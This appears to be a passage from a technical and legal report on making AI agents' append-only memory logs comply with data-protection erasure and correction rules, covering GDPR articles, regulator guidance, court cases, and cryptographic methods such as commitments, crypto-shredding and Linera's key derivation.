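The rules for sparing and setting aside entries may be part of the reason. A step counts as independently supported if at least one of its sources is untouched. The two-day estimate rests on Mara's remark and on the carrier's delivery times, and nobody has questioned the carrier, so the estimate would survive if Lyon were retracted. When Chae and colleagues adapted this check to their own test, it repaired nothing, because every conclusion had at least one untouched input. Their rules needed all their inputs,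 whereas Wang and colleagues had separate pieces of evidence in mind. A plain list of links doesn't show which case applies, so an agent's log should record its reasons in the form of Doyle's justifications. In that form, a conclusion with one justification that has two conditions loses its support if either condition fails, while a conclusion with two single-condition justifications loses it only if both fail.

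The system also keeps using an unsupported conclusion unless the conclusion repeats a distinctive detail from the faulty memory, such as a number, date or identifier. It would therefore keep using "Order from Orlo on Wednesdays", which shares no such detail with the faulty memory "Orlo ships from Lyon".

None of this changes anything outside the agent's own records, and rerunning the order step would buy the bearings twice. Wang and colleagues therefore require either a tool that can be reset or a compensating action suited to the case. If Orlo hasn't shipped the bearings, the assistant can cancel the order. If they are on their way, it can warn Mara that they will be late and offer to buy a few from a nearby supplier. Each is a new action with its own costs, so the assistant should ask Mara before spending more money to make up for its mistake.

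## What must be corrected, erased or kept under data protection law?

Unlike Lyon or the fraudster's account, the driver's phone number is correct, and the assistant could keep using it for years. Mara may still have to erase it because the driver has asked her to.

If Mara's workshop is in the EU, his request comes under the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). The GDPR covers personal data, which is any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Mara is the controller because she decides why and how her assistant uses the data. A company that runs the assistant's memory for her is probably a processor, which acts on her instructions and has to help her answer such requests. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activities doesn't apply, because she is buying parts for a business.

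### What the GDPR requires

Mara must follow the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR even if nobody complains. The accuracy principle requires her to take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purposes she uses them for. The storage limitation principle forbids her from keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than those purposes require. She must also be able to show that she complies, which is a reason to keep some records.

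Articles 16 to 19 cover what the driver can demand and whom Mara must then tell. Each has a rough counterpart among the operations on an append-only memory:

| Article | Rule | Closest operation |
|---|---|---|
| 16, rectification | The person can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by a supplementary statement. | Append a correction and change the current view |
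| 17, erasure | The person can have data erased on any of six grounds, unless one of five exceptions applies. | Erase the text and its copies |
| 18, restriction | In four situations, the controller may store the data but do almost nothing else with them. | Hide the entry and lock it |
| 19, notice | The controller must tell everyone who received the data about the change, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. | Trace the messages, prompts and tool calls that contained the entry |

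The article on restriction comes closest to what many memory systems do when they "delete" something. The GDPR defines restriction as marking stored data to limit their future processing, and Kumiho and P-Mem also mark an old entry and keep its text. But legal restriction is stricter, because Mara could store the data but otherwise use them only with the driver's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for an important public interest. An auditor couldn't read them out of general interest.

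Restriction replaces erasure only in four cases: while the controller checks a claim that the data are wrong, while it considers an objection, if the person prefers restriction to the erasure of data that the controller processed unlawfully, or if the person needs the data for a legal claim after the controller has finished with them. Otherwise, marking an entry as superseded does not satisfy a valid request for erasure.

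The exceptions to erasure cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. There is no exception for keeping a log complete. Each exception applies only "to the extent that" processing is necessary for its purpose. If Mara has to keep a delivery notice for the tax office, that justifies one copy in her accounts, but not a second copy in the store the assistant searches every day.

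### The driver's number and the conclusions about him

Mara never asked the driver for consent, so her legal basis for keeping his number is probably her legitimate interest in receiving her parts. He can therefore object on grounds relating to his own situation. She must then stop using the number unless she can show compelling grounds that override his interests, or needs it for a legal claim. Compelling grounds would be hard to show, since the assistant can call Orlo's office when the gate is shut. If he no longer delivers to her, she no longer needs the number, which is itself a ground for erasure. She has to act without undue delay and tell him what she has done within a month, or within three months if the request is complex.

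He may not know what else the assistant has stored. Under Article 15, he can ask for a copy of his data and any available information about where it came from. If he then asks Mara to erase everything about him, she has to consider the assistant's conclusions too, because the GDPR's definition of personal data doesn't distinguish between source memories and derived ones.

| Entry | What Mara should do |
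|---|---|
| The delivery notice with his number | Erase the number and anything else that identifies him. The list of parts can stay. |
| "Call [his number] when the gate is shut" | Erase the number. The assistant can store "Call Orlo's office when the gate is shut" instead. |
| "Orlo's driver is often late" | Erase it if it identifies him. It does if Orlo has only ever sent one driver, even without a name. |
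| "Orlo delivers on Thursdays" | Probably keep it, because it is about the supplier's timetable. |
| The record of a call to him on June 12 | Keep the fact that the assistant made a call about a delivery. Erase the number. |

Erasure therefore affects different descendants from retraction, because the software has to look for entries that contain the person's data or say something about him, rather than for conclusions that have lost their support. "Orlo delivers on Thursdays" may rest entirely on the driver's messages, but it is still true after Mara erases them. A system like MEMOREPAIR, which withdraws every descendant of a deleted item, removes more than the law requires. Following links can also miss copies. If Mara typed the number into a message herself, no link connects that message to the delivery notice, so the software has to search the text as well.

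Mara also has to tell recipients about the erasure, including a courier if the assistant passed the number to one. The GDPR counts an organisation as a recipient even if it works for the controller, so a company that ran the language model on prompts containing the number is one too. A full log of prompts and tool calls makes it easy to find, in June, who received data that arrived in March, and without it Mara would mostly be guessing.

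### When an added correction is enough

Inaccurate data come up more often than requests for total removal, and an append-only log is easier to defend legally in these cases. Article 16 mentions a supplementary statement only as a way to complete incomplete data. It requires inaccurate data to be rectified but doesn't specify how. Whether Mara can leave the old text in place therefore depends on what the entry is supposed to show.

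The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, applies an accuracy principle with the same wording and gives the example of someone who moves from London to Manchester. A record that they live in London is now inaccurate, but a record that they once lived there is still accurate. The ICO also accepts records of mistakes, as long as they aren't misleading about the facts. A patient's file may keep a wrong diagnosis after doctors have corrected it, because the diagnosis explains the treatment the patient received. An energy supplier that closes a customer's account by mistake can keep a record of the closure even if the customer wants it erased, because the closure did happen, but the record must make the error clear.

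Under this guidance, inaccuracy alone doesn't give a person the right to erasure, but the ICO considers it good practice to consider a request to erase inaccurate data. For health records, NHS England's *Amending patient and service user records* asks staff who later change an entry to explain fully why. A log in which each correction identifies the entry it corrects and includes a reason would meet that standard fairly well.

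The wording of the original entry also matters, because a report of what Orlo's dispatcher said stays accurate even if the dispatcher was wrong. According to the ICO, a record must make clear that an opinion is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is. If the opinion turns out to rest on inaccurate data, the record should include that fact. Suppose the assistant stored "The driver is unreliable" because another driver made two late deliveries. Mara can keep a record that the assistant drew this conclusion in May, but only with a note that the evidence was about someone else, and the assistant must stop acting on the conclusion.

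The condition that a record must not mislead is harder for an agent to meet than for a hospital. A doctor who opens a paper file sees the wrong diagnosis and the correction together. An agent may retrieve only the old entry, or retrieve both and still use the wrong one. An appended correction is therefore adequate only if the software shows it wherever the old entry appears, or keeps the old entry out of ordinary prompts.

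The Court of Justice of the EU, the bloc's highest court, also judges accuracy by purpose. In 2014, Hungary granted an Iranian citizen refugee status on the basis of their transgender identity. Medical certificates recorded that the refugee was born female and had a male gender identity, but the asylum register listed them as female. In March 2025, the court held that Hungary could not demand proof of surgery before correcting the register (summarised in the court's *GDPR and transgender identity*, 2025). According to the legal publisher Lexxion, the court reasoned that if the register recorded gender to identify people, the correct entry was the gender the person lived as. The ruling concerns the value officials read as current, which corresponds to the current view in an agent's memory. A dated history of earlier values serves a different purpose, so its accuracy has to be judged separately.

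### The baptismal register in Ghent

A pending case concerns a Belgian man, baptised as a child, who asked the Diocese of Ghent to remove every reference to him from its paper and digital registers. The diocese struck through his data but left them legible, and recorded that he had left the Church. This is like a database tombstone, which marks a record as deleted without erasing it.

Regulators disagree about whether such a note is enough. BvD's *Pursuing Religion Is a Fundamental Right, but So Is Data Protection* reports that the Irish authority accepted a supplementary statement that the person no longer wishes to be identified as a Roman Catholic. The Belgian authority ordered the diocese to erase the data, finding that keeping sensitive data for life about someone who had asked to leave was neither proportional nor strictly necessary. The diocese challenged the order, and a Brussels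 court asked the Court of Justice whether a person has a right to erasure in a baptismal register. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *according to the be dpa a baptized person has the right* explains that the court also asked whether a note in the margin can count as erasure.

Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court of Justice of the EU but can't bind it, gave her opinion on October 1, 2026. The court's press release in Spanish, *Abogada General Medina* (2026), sets out her reasoning. In her view, the GDPR applies to the register because it is a structured set of personal data. The diocese may have held the data lawfully until the man objected, but after that it can keep them only if it shows compelling legitimate grounds. The proper administration of sacraments could be such a ground, but a national court has to decide whether the data are necessary for it and weigh the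 Church's freedom of religion against the man's rights, case by case.

The opinion is less favourable to the diocese on the note itself. *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase* (Rijo, 2026) reports that striking through an entry does not count as erasure. The judgment should come in 2027, according to InfoVaticana's *El Tribunal de Justicia de la UE resolverá en 2027* (2026).

If the court agrees with Medina, a controller that leaves the text readable can't claim to have erased it and will have to justify keeping it. The diocese might still succeed, because the Church regards baptism as having permanent consequences. Mara would find it much harder to explain why her workshop needs to keep a former driver's number for life.

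### Two memories in the Spanish guidance

The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) applies these rules directly to agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026). It distinguishes the working memory an agent uses for its tasks from the logs that record how the system and its outside services ran. The agency expects designers to build support for access, rectification, erasure, restriction and objection into both from the start, though designers often consider erasure only for working memory.

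The guidance treats logs as both a protection and a danger. They allow audits, deter abuse and show who accessed personal data. But they can also leak, be used to monitor employees, or end up as training data for a model. The risk grows when several tasks share one component. If the same language model handles a company's orders, complaints and job applications, its log collects the prompts and conclusions from all of them, including facts about people who have nothing to do with a given task.

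To prevent this, the AEPD suggests a selective "no log" policy. The shared model records only the origin and type of each request, while the content goes into a separate log for each task, under the controller's own rules. The agency also recommends separating working memory by task, case and user, replacing names in logs with codes, and setting different expiry periods for different categories of data. The controller should also be able to switch off persistent memory for risky subtasks. The agency distinguishes this from prompting the model to disregard what it has stored, which leaves the data in place.

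Other parts of the same guidance call for extensive logging. To make a decision repeatable, the controller might keep the inputs, the data passed between intermediate steps and the model's random settings. To make data traceable, it might log every source the agent consulted and every service that processed the information. These aims conflict with minimal logging unless the controller decides where to keep each record and for how long.

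Mara could keep separate logs for orders and deliveries. The order log would contain her remarks about Lyon and the assistant's calculations, and she could keep it for years. She could delete the delivery log, which would contain the driver's messages, after a few months. The AEPD doesn't specify retention periods, so she would have to choose and justify her own. The separation would fail if the assistant copied the driver's number into a note about an order, which an agent trying to be helpful is likely to do.

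Under the guidance, an organisation whose customer-service agent stores old cases to improve its answers should consider whether the memory needs past customers' personal data. Often it won't, because a general lesson would be enough. Replacing records with lessons may make some agents worse at their work, though. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on puzzles and similar tasks, agents did better with raw records than with lessons.

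### Backups and rebuilt memories

Organisations often fail to erase every copy of personal data. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (European Data Protection Board, 2026) reports on a 2025 investigation in which 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests. The authorities received questionnaire answers from 764 controllers and rated overall compliance as "average". Each authority chose which controllers to ask, and most relied on what controllers reported about their own practices, so the study is better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are.

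Half of the authorities that responded raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no specific procedure for them and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. Overwrite intervals ranged from a month to much longer. The EDPB has yet to explain what "without undue delay" means for a backup, but it lists replacing the personal data in a backup with random characters as a good practice.

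The EDPB accepts that changing a backup may be unwise, since its purpose is to preserve data intact in case of an attack or a crash. But the controller then has to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again, as far as possible, whenever it restores a system. This comes up more often for an agent with an event-sourced memory than for most software, because loading an old snapshot, replaying an old copy of the log or moving the assistant to a new machine can each bring the driver's number back. Mara therefore needs to keep a list of erasures outside the backup. The list should identify entries by their entry numbers and omit their contents, so that it doesn't become another copy of the erased data.

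Regulations under California's consumer privacy law explicitly let a business delay deleting data in an archive or backup until it restores that system or next uses it for a sale, a disclosure or a commercial purpose. A log that an assistant searches every day would hardly qualify as a backup. The Californian right to deletion is also narrower because it covers only information the business collected from the person, which arguably leaves out conclusions the business drew itself.

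Some controllers in the EDPB study anonymised data instead of deleting them. That can be lawful, but several authorities found controllers that had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes. Changing the driver's name to "Driver 7" doesn't make him anonymous if the delivery schedule shows who Driver 7 is.

The study also recommends that controllers check that data has been erased and be able to demonstrate it. This meets part of the auditor's need. The log can contain an entry such as "July 8: erased the phone number in entry 212 at the person's request", which documents the erasure without repeating the number. The driver's letter is harder to handle because it has his name on it. Mara can keep it separately for as long as he might dispute what she did, and then destroy it too.

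### Laws that require records

Other laws require organisations to keep records, and designers sometimes cite them as a reason never to delete anything. The EU's AI Act is the most relevant to agents. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An assistant that buys bearings almost certainly isn't high-risk, but one that ranked job applicants for Mara's workshop would be.

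These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The AI Act conflicts with the GDPR less than it might seem to. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act doesn't require permanent storage or a log that nobody can change. A log that expires after a year could comply with both laws if the controller can explain why it needs a year.

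Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires stockbrokers to keep business records, many of them for three or six years. For decades, brokers had to store electronic records on media that nobody could rewrite or erase. Under amendments the commission adopted in 2022, a broker may instead use a system with a complete audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, and it must allow the broker to re-create the original record.

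Under this alternative, the broker can change the working copy, as Mara's assistant can change its current view, but must keep the original until the retention period ends. It is therefore wrong to describe the alternative as permission to delete, as is sometimes done. The rule shows that a regulator concerned with fraud can accept software controls in place of a physically unchangeable disk. It also sets an end date for most records, after which the broker may erase them.

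The sharpest clash so far between deleting data and keeping it came from the New York Times's ongoing copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The Times wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced, and in May 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removes a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it, but under the order it had to keep chats that users deleted that summer. The order did not cover business customers with an agreement that OpenAI would retain nothing. The duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that the judge approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the Times had identified.

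For users in the EU, such an order creates a conflict that careful design can't remove. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member-state law, which excludes US court orders and Rule 17a-4. A company could rely on the exception for legal claims, which has no such limit, but it would have to argue that it needs each person's deleted chats for the lawsuit. That is hard to do for millions of people whose conversations have nothing to do with newspapers. Under Article 48, a foreign judgment ordering a company to transfer or disclose personal data can be enforced only under an international agreement, though other legal grounds for transfer remain open. If a company erases data on a fixed schedule before any dispute begins, a court has less data to order it to preserve.

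### Setting a purpose and a period for each entry

Many organisations have trouble with that schedule. The EDPB describes one controller that couldn't tell which retention period belonged to which activity and applied the longest one to everything. An append-only log does the same by default, with a longest period of forever. One practice the study recommends is a "data deletion matrix", which lists each type of data with its legal basis and its retention period. A version for Mara might look like this:

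| Data | Why she keeps them | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, invoices and payments | Tax and accounting law | The end of the period that national law sets |
| The assistant's reasons for an order | To check its decisions and answer complaints | The end of the period for complaints about the order |
| The driver's number | To reach him about a delivery | He stops delivering, or objects successfully |
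| Full prompts and model replies | To find faults | A few months, unless she is investigating something |
| The fraudster's page and account number | To recover her money | The claim is settled or too old to bring |

The last row resolves the apparent conflict between erasure and the investigation of poisoned memories. If the fraudster is a real person, his account number is personal data, but he can't have it erased while Mara needs it for a claim against him. Accuracy and a complete history are also largely compatible, because a dated record of a mistake is accurate as history. Names and phone numbers are usually irrelevant to the reasons behind an order, so Mara can remove them early and keep the rest.

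The question is harder when the assistant's decision was about the person himself. Suppose the assistant concluded that the driver was unreliable and asked Orlo to send someone else. The driver finds out and asks Mara to erase the entries. If he later accuses her of making him lose work, both of them may need those entries as evidence. She can refuse if she needs them to defend a legal claim, although the GDPR's text doesn't specify how likely that claim has to be. He can ask for restriction instead of erasure if he needs the entries himself. But if nobody expects a claim and he insists, Mara will probably have to erase them, even though an auditor who arrives a year later won't be able to find out why the assistant asked for another driver.

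A log that can never lose an entry cannot comply with storage limitation. Every row in Mara's table has an end date, and the limit applies on that date whether or not the driver has written to her. She can meet it only if her software can make the text unrecoverable while keeping the surrounding record intact.

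## How can data be erased from a log that cannot be rewritten?

Suppose entry 212 in Mara's log is the delivery notice with the driver's phone number. She could blank out the number, but the log's hash chain would then no longer match the later hash her accountant has. He would know that somebody had changed the log but not what they had changed, so an honest erasure would look just like an attempt to hide a bad order. Mara could send him a new hash, but he would have to take her word that she had altered nothing else.

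To avoid this, a designer has to plan for erasure before the software writes the entry, by deciding what goes into the log and what the hash covers.

### Keeping the number outside the log

*Eventsourcing Patterns* (Verraes, 2019) describes the most direct method, which is to store sensitive text in a separate database that allows deletion and put only a reference to it in the log. In its example, the log entry for a new customer contains a customer number, the date, the membership status and a link to a record with the customer's name, birthday and hobbies. After a removal request, the company deletes that record or fills it with placeholders such as "John Doe", and leaves the log unchanged.

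Entry 212 would then read "Delivery notice from Orlo, contact 31", and the database would hold the driver's details under 31. When Mara deletes them, no entry changes, so all the hashes still match. A replay still runs, but it gives a different result because the number is missing, so the log alone is no longer enough to rebuild the past state. Mara also has to delete any snapshot from before the erasure, since it may contain the number.

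Replay is harder if the number was in a prompt. In ActiveGraph, for instance, a request with a blank in place of the number has a different hash, so the runtime won't find the model's stored reply. That reply may also quote the number. If it does, it belongs in the separate database too.

This method leaves the reference behind. Anyone reading the log can see that contact 31 appears in certain entries, which may be enough to identify him if Orlo has only one driver. In Verraes's example, Alice exchanges messages with Bob and Charlie. After her deletion request, her name in the records becomes Jane Doe, but they still show that she is a friend of both men. Other programs may also have copied the details. Verraes suggests announcing the deletion in a new entry so that these programs can delete their copies, though it is better if they never keep any.

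### Hashes and commitments

Moving the number out of the log also removes it from the hash chain's protection. Somebody could change the number in the database, and the log would still pass every check. The software could make such a change detectable by putting a hash of the number in entry 212, but a plain hash does little to hide a phone number. Nine unknown digits allow only a billion possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes to find the match.

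The solution is to add a long random value $r$ to the number $m$ before hashing:

$$c = H(r, m)$$

The log stores $c$, and the database stores $m$ and $r$. While both exist, an auditor can recompute $c$ and confirm that nobody has changed the number. Once Mara deletes $m$ and $r$, an attacker trying to recover the number from $c$ would have to guess $r$ as well, which is infeasible if $r$ is 32 random bytes. Cryptographers call $c$ a commitment, because whoever wrote it can't later pass off a different number as the original.

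Some commitments hide the number even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. In Pedersen's scheme, $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows which power of $g$ equals $h$. The commitment is

$$C = g^m h^r$$

For every other number $m'$ there is an $r'$ that gives the same $C$, so $C$ contains no information about which number Mara stored. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) describe such a commitment as useless once the original data and the random value are gone.

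In Pedersen's scheme, someone who worked out which power of $g$ equals $h$ could deceive the auditor by making $C$ fit a false number. This risk is usually acceptable because the commitment has to prevent cheating only until Mara deletes the number, but must protect the driver's privacy for as long as the log exists.

After the random value is deleted, the auditor can no longer check what the number was. If the driver later disputes which number was in entry 212, nobody can use the commitment to settle the dispute.

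### Redaction in Claude Managed Agents

Redaction removes the text of an entry but keeps its date, author and other metadata. Anthropic offers it in Claude Managed Agents, its service for developers who run agents. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes the memory as a store of text documents that the agent reads and edits like files. Every change creates an immutable version, which only redaction can alter under the rules in Anthropic's *Memory Versions*.

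Suppose Mara's assistant used this service and kept its notes on Orlo in one file. It added the driver's number in June and edited the file five times before he asked for erasure on July 8, so six versions now contain his number. If Mara deletes the file, the agent can no longer read it, but she can still retrieve the old versions through the developer interface because they belong to the store, not the file.

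Anthropic keeps each version for 30 days after it was written and may delete it after that. But if the file still exists, Anthropic keeps its recent versions regardless of their age. If the assistant rarely edits a file, a version from March may still be there in July, so Mara can't rely on the number being deleted after 30 days.

To erase the number, she has to find and redact each version that contains it. She can't redact the current version of an existing file, so she first has to save a new version without the number or delete the file. Redaction blanks the text, file path, size and SHA-256 hash. It keeps the kind of change, the time, and the session, user, service account or API key that made it.

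Blanking the hash is sensible, because someone could otherwise use it to test guesses at a short text. But an auditor then can't check a supposed copy of the old text against the history.

In a hash chain, redaction works only if the chain covers a commitment to the text instead of the text itself. If $d_i$ is the metadata of entry $i$ and $c_i$ is the commitment, each hash is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, d_i,\, c_i)$$

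Mara can then delete the text and its random value without changing any hash.

Redaction in Managed Agents also removes more than the number, because it blanks a whole version of the file. If the file contained twenty facts about Orlo, Mara would lose the history of all twenty for those weeks. Storing one fact per file would avoid this, as it would in Kumiho.

Redacting the versions doesn't remove every copy of the data either. Session transcripts also include the agent's reads and writes, and Anthropic keeps these transcripts until the developer deletes them. Because versions may disappear after 30 days, a developer who wants a longer history has to export it. The exported copies would help Mara's auditor, but redaction doesn't change them.

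### Destroying the key

In crypto-shredding, Mara stores the number in the log only in encrypted form and erases it by destroying the key. In *Eventsourcing Patterns* (2019), Verraes recommends a separate key for each customer. The main advantage of crypto-shredding is that destroying a key makes every copy of the text encrypted with it unreadable, including copies in backups. If Mara had kept the number in a separate database, old backups of that database would still contain it after the number was deleted.

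She must be able to destroy every copy of a key, so she can't keep the keys in her ordinary backups. Without those backups, she could lose a key by accident, along with everything it protects. She also needs a separate key for each combination of person and purpose, because she may have to keep the driver's name on a signed receipt for the tax office after erasing his phone number.

The table compares the effects of the four methods on the log.

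| Method | What Mara destroys | What stays in the log | Hash chain | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text stored outside the log | The outside record | A reference | Unchanged | Finds a missing record |
| Commitment | The outside record and its random value | The commitment | Unchanged | Finds a missing record |
| Redaction | The text in the entry | Date, author and type of change | Breaks, unless it covers only metadata and a commitment | Finds a blank |
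| Crypto-shredding | The key | The encrypted text | Unchanged if it covers the encrypted text | Can't decrypt the text |

None of these methods removes conclusions that the assistant has already drawn from the text and stored elsewhere. Verraes points out that, with crypto-shredding, a program may already have used the decrypted data to compute a new sensitive value.

It is also uncertain whether destroying a key legally counts as erasure. Verraes quotes a reader, Harrison J. Brown, whose lawyer thought it doesn't, because encrypted personal data are still personal data. The EDPB agrees, though it accepts that destroying the key makes the text unintelligible until someone breaks the encryption, provided the key hadn't already leaked. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, recognises destroying keys as a way to wipe storage media. Its revised guidelines add advice on how to destroy the keys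 and when it may be acceptable for an outside party to manage them.

A permanent log needs encryption that lasts forever, but if Mara deletes each year's entries after ten years, the encryption only has to last that long. She can keep the last hash of the deleted year as the new starting point of the chain, so the remaining entries can still be checked.

### The EU guidelines on blockchains

The EDPB adopted the final version of its blockchain guidelines in July 2026. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many participants copy and extend by agreement. Mara's log isn't shared, and the guidelines partly exclude chains that a single organisation runs for itself. But the EDPB suggests that its measures could be useful for any blockchain with personal data, and its reasoning about hard-to-delete data also applies to her log.

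The EDPB advises against storing personal data on a blockchain. Anything that has to be stored there should mainly serve to prove that data kept elsewhere exist, as a pointer or a commitment does. One passage of the EDPB's guidelines accepts a hash made with a secret key for this purpose, but another advises against putting any hashed personal data on the chain, so a commitment is the safer choice.

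A controller can't defend a failure to comply by arguing that deletion is technically impossible. If the designers didn't plan for deletion, the controller may have to delete the whole blockchain. Mara would have even less of an excuse than the users of a public blockchain, who need all the participants to agree to a change and update their copies. She controls the main copy of her log and could rewrite it herself, though it would then lose its value as evidence.

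The EDPB also says that a controller who wants to keep data for the lifetime of the blockchain must show that this is necessary and proportionate. If the off-chain data are gone and nobody can identify the person from what remains, the emptied entry can stay so that others can verify the rest of the chain. Entry 212 could stay in Mara's log on that basis.

The EDPB accepts that a later entry cancelling an earlier one can sometimes satisfy the right to rectification, even though the earlier entry stays visible. In other cases the controller has to erase the wrong data. The guidelines give no test for telling these cases apart, but the ICO's distinction between a record of the past and a misleading statement about the present would be a reasonable one.

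Some commenters on the 2025 draft argued that a blockchain's immutability takes precedence over the GDPR. In its consultation report, the EDPB (2026) lists this argument among the misinterpretations it rejected. The final version differs from the draft mostly in terminology.

### Finding what the model wrote from a deleted message

Erasing the number from the delivery notice leaves it in the note about the gate and in any weekly summary the assistant wrote from that note. Current memory systems handle such cases very badly. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested six of them on 135 requests to forget something. The requirements for passing included removing what the user specified and keeping the rest of the memory intact. No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests, or about two, and most passed none.

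*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows similar failures in commercial chatbots. In one example, a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and the fact came up again in the next exchange. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but later mentioned it because the fact was still in the chat history. Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but the information survived indirectly in other replies that depended on the deleted prompts.

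Ohrimenko proposes deleting every message that the model could have written from the unwanted one. If message $m$ was in the prompt when the model wrote $m'$, then $m'$ has to go too, along with everything the model wrote with $m'$ in its prompt. The full set to delete is

$$D(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' \text{ written with } m \text{ in the prompt}} D(m')$$

In a sample conversation, a user says "I live in Paris" in message 1 and later asks for help with other things. Message 8 reveals the city, although message 1 was no longer in the prompt when the model wrote it. The prompt did include message 4, which the model had written after seeing message 1.

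Most chatbots include the latest exchange in every prompt, so each reply depends on the one before, and deleting one message means deleting everything after it. DeLLM, the system Ohrimenko built, therefore starts a new session for each question and gives the model at most five earlier messages, chosen by similarity. It records which messages it gave the model in a provenance graph and follows the links when a user asks for a deletion.

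Ohrimenko tested DeLLM with biographies of invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. The table gives the percentage of questions about the deleted facts that each system answered correctly. The systems without memory never saw the facts, so their scores measure how often a model guesses correctly.

| System | Model | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | GPT-4.1 nano | 32.5 | 32.5 |
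| Ordinary memory | GPT-4.1 nano | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| DeLLM | GPT-4.1 nano | 95.0 | 27.5 |
| No memory | GPT-5 nano | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Ordinary memory | GPT-5 nano | 89.0 | 95.0 |
| DeLLM | GPT-5 nano | 92.5 | 37.5 |

With ordinary memory, GPT-5 nano answered questions about facts more accurately after the user asked it to forget them. Ohrimenko suggests that this happened because the requests repeated the facts closer to the questions. DeLLM doesn't store deletion requests by default. Its accuracy on facts the user hadn't asked to delete rose from 83.5% to 89.3% with GPT-4.1 nano.

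Searching for similar text and deleting the matches worked less well than DeLLM. On 20 invented personas, a fairly loose search cut accuracy on the deleted facts to 9%, but it also cut accuracy on the other facts from 100% to 86%. To match DeLLM's deletion rate, the search had to be so loose that accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8%.

Giving the model only five messages can also make it miss things. On another test, which asked questions about long conversations between two people, GPT-4.1 nano scored 79% with DeLLM and 84% when it had the whole conversation.

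Ohrimenko's definition of deletion requires only that the model can't see the messages again, so the software may mark them as unavailable instead of destroying them. That would keep the driver's number out of the assistant's prompts, but anyone with access to the files could still read it.

### Linera's chain of keys

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) combines provenance with crypto-shredding. In its system, Linera, the key to each derived memory depends on the keys to the memories it came from. If the software destroys its ability to compute a memory's key, it also loses the keys to everything derived from that memory.

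Each memory $o$ has a random tag $t_o$. A function $F$ turns the tag and a master secret $S$ into a key. The key to a source memory is

$$k_o = F(S, t_o)$$

The key to a derived memory with parents $p_1, \dots, p_m$ mixes their keys with its own value of $F$:

$$k_o = \text{KDF}\big(k_{p_1}, \dots, k_{p_m},\, F(S, t_o)\big)$$

KDF is a standard function for deriving one key from other secrets. In Mara's case, the software can't open the weekly summary without the gate note's key, and it can't compute the gate note's key without the delivery notice's key. Because each derived memory also has its own value of $F$, Mara can erase the summary alone and keep the notice.

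To erase the notice, the software changes $S$ so that $F$ can no longer be computed from it for the notice's tag but still can for all other tags. Cryptographers call this puncturing. The values of $F$ are the leaves of a tree in which the secrets of two sibling nodes are computed from the secret of the node above them, and nobody can compute the upper secret from the lower ones.

Suppose tags have three binary digits, so there are eight leaves, and the notice has tag 010. The software replaces the root secret with the secrets at nodes 1, 00 and 011. Node 1 produces the four leaves that start with 1, node 00 produces 000 and 001, and node 011 is itself a leaf. Together they give every leaf except 010, which nothing left in the system can produce. Linera's tags have 32 digits, so one puncture adds at most 32 secrets, which take up a little over a kilobyte.

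The software can erase the gate note and the summary without finding them or changing the encrypted entries, so a hash chain over those entries stays valid. To shrink the list of secrets, Linera can also re-encrypt every readable memory under a new master secret. This optional step fits less well with an append-only log because it produces new entries. But the list took up only about 95 kilobytes after 100 erasures, so Mara could put this off for years.

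The guarantee depends on knowing the parents. Linera counts everything in the model's prompt as a parent of what the model wrote, because any of it could have influenced the text. Ameur and colleagues prove that an attacker who later obtains all the files ever stored, including backups, and the current master secret learns nothing about the content of the erased memories. This holds only if the attacker has no older copy of the master secret, because a single old backup of it would undo the erasures made since.

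### Seventy-one planted secrets

To test the system, Ameur and colleagues added 71 messages with invented secrets, such as a door code, to ten long conversations from LoCoMo. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, wrote summaries and facts from the conversations. For 60 of the 71 messages, it copied the exact secret into at least one summary or fact. The user then asked the system to forget all 71 messages, and an attacker received every file and the current keys.

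| Method | Secrets recovered, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| One key per object | 67 |
| Linera, with three likely parents per memory | 13 |
| Linera, with the whole prompt as parents | 0 |

The count includes cases where the attacker recovered only the topic, for example that the user had mentioned a door code. With one key per object, all 67 leaks came from what the model had written, and 60 of them exposed the exact secret. Destroying the key to the original message didn't prevent these leaks, because each derived memory had its own key. The 13 leaks in the third row revealed only topics. They happened because the software chose the three most similar texts as parents and sometimes missed the secret message.

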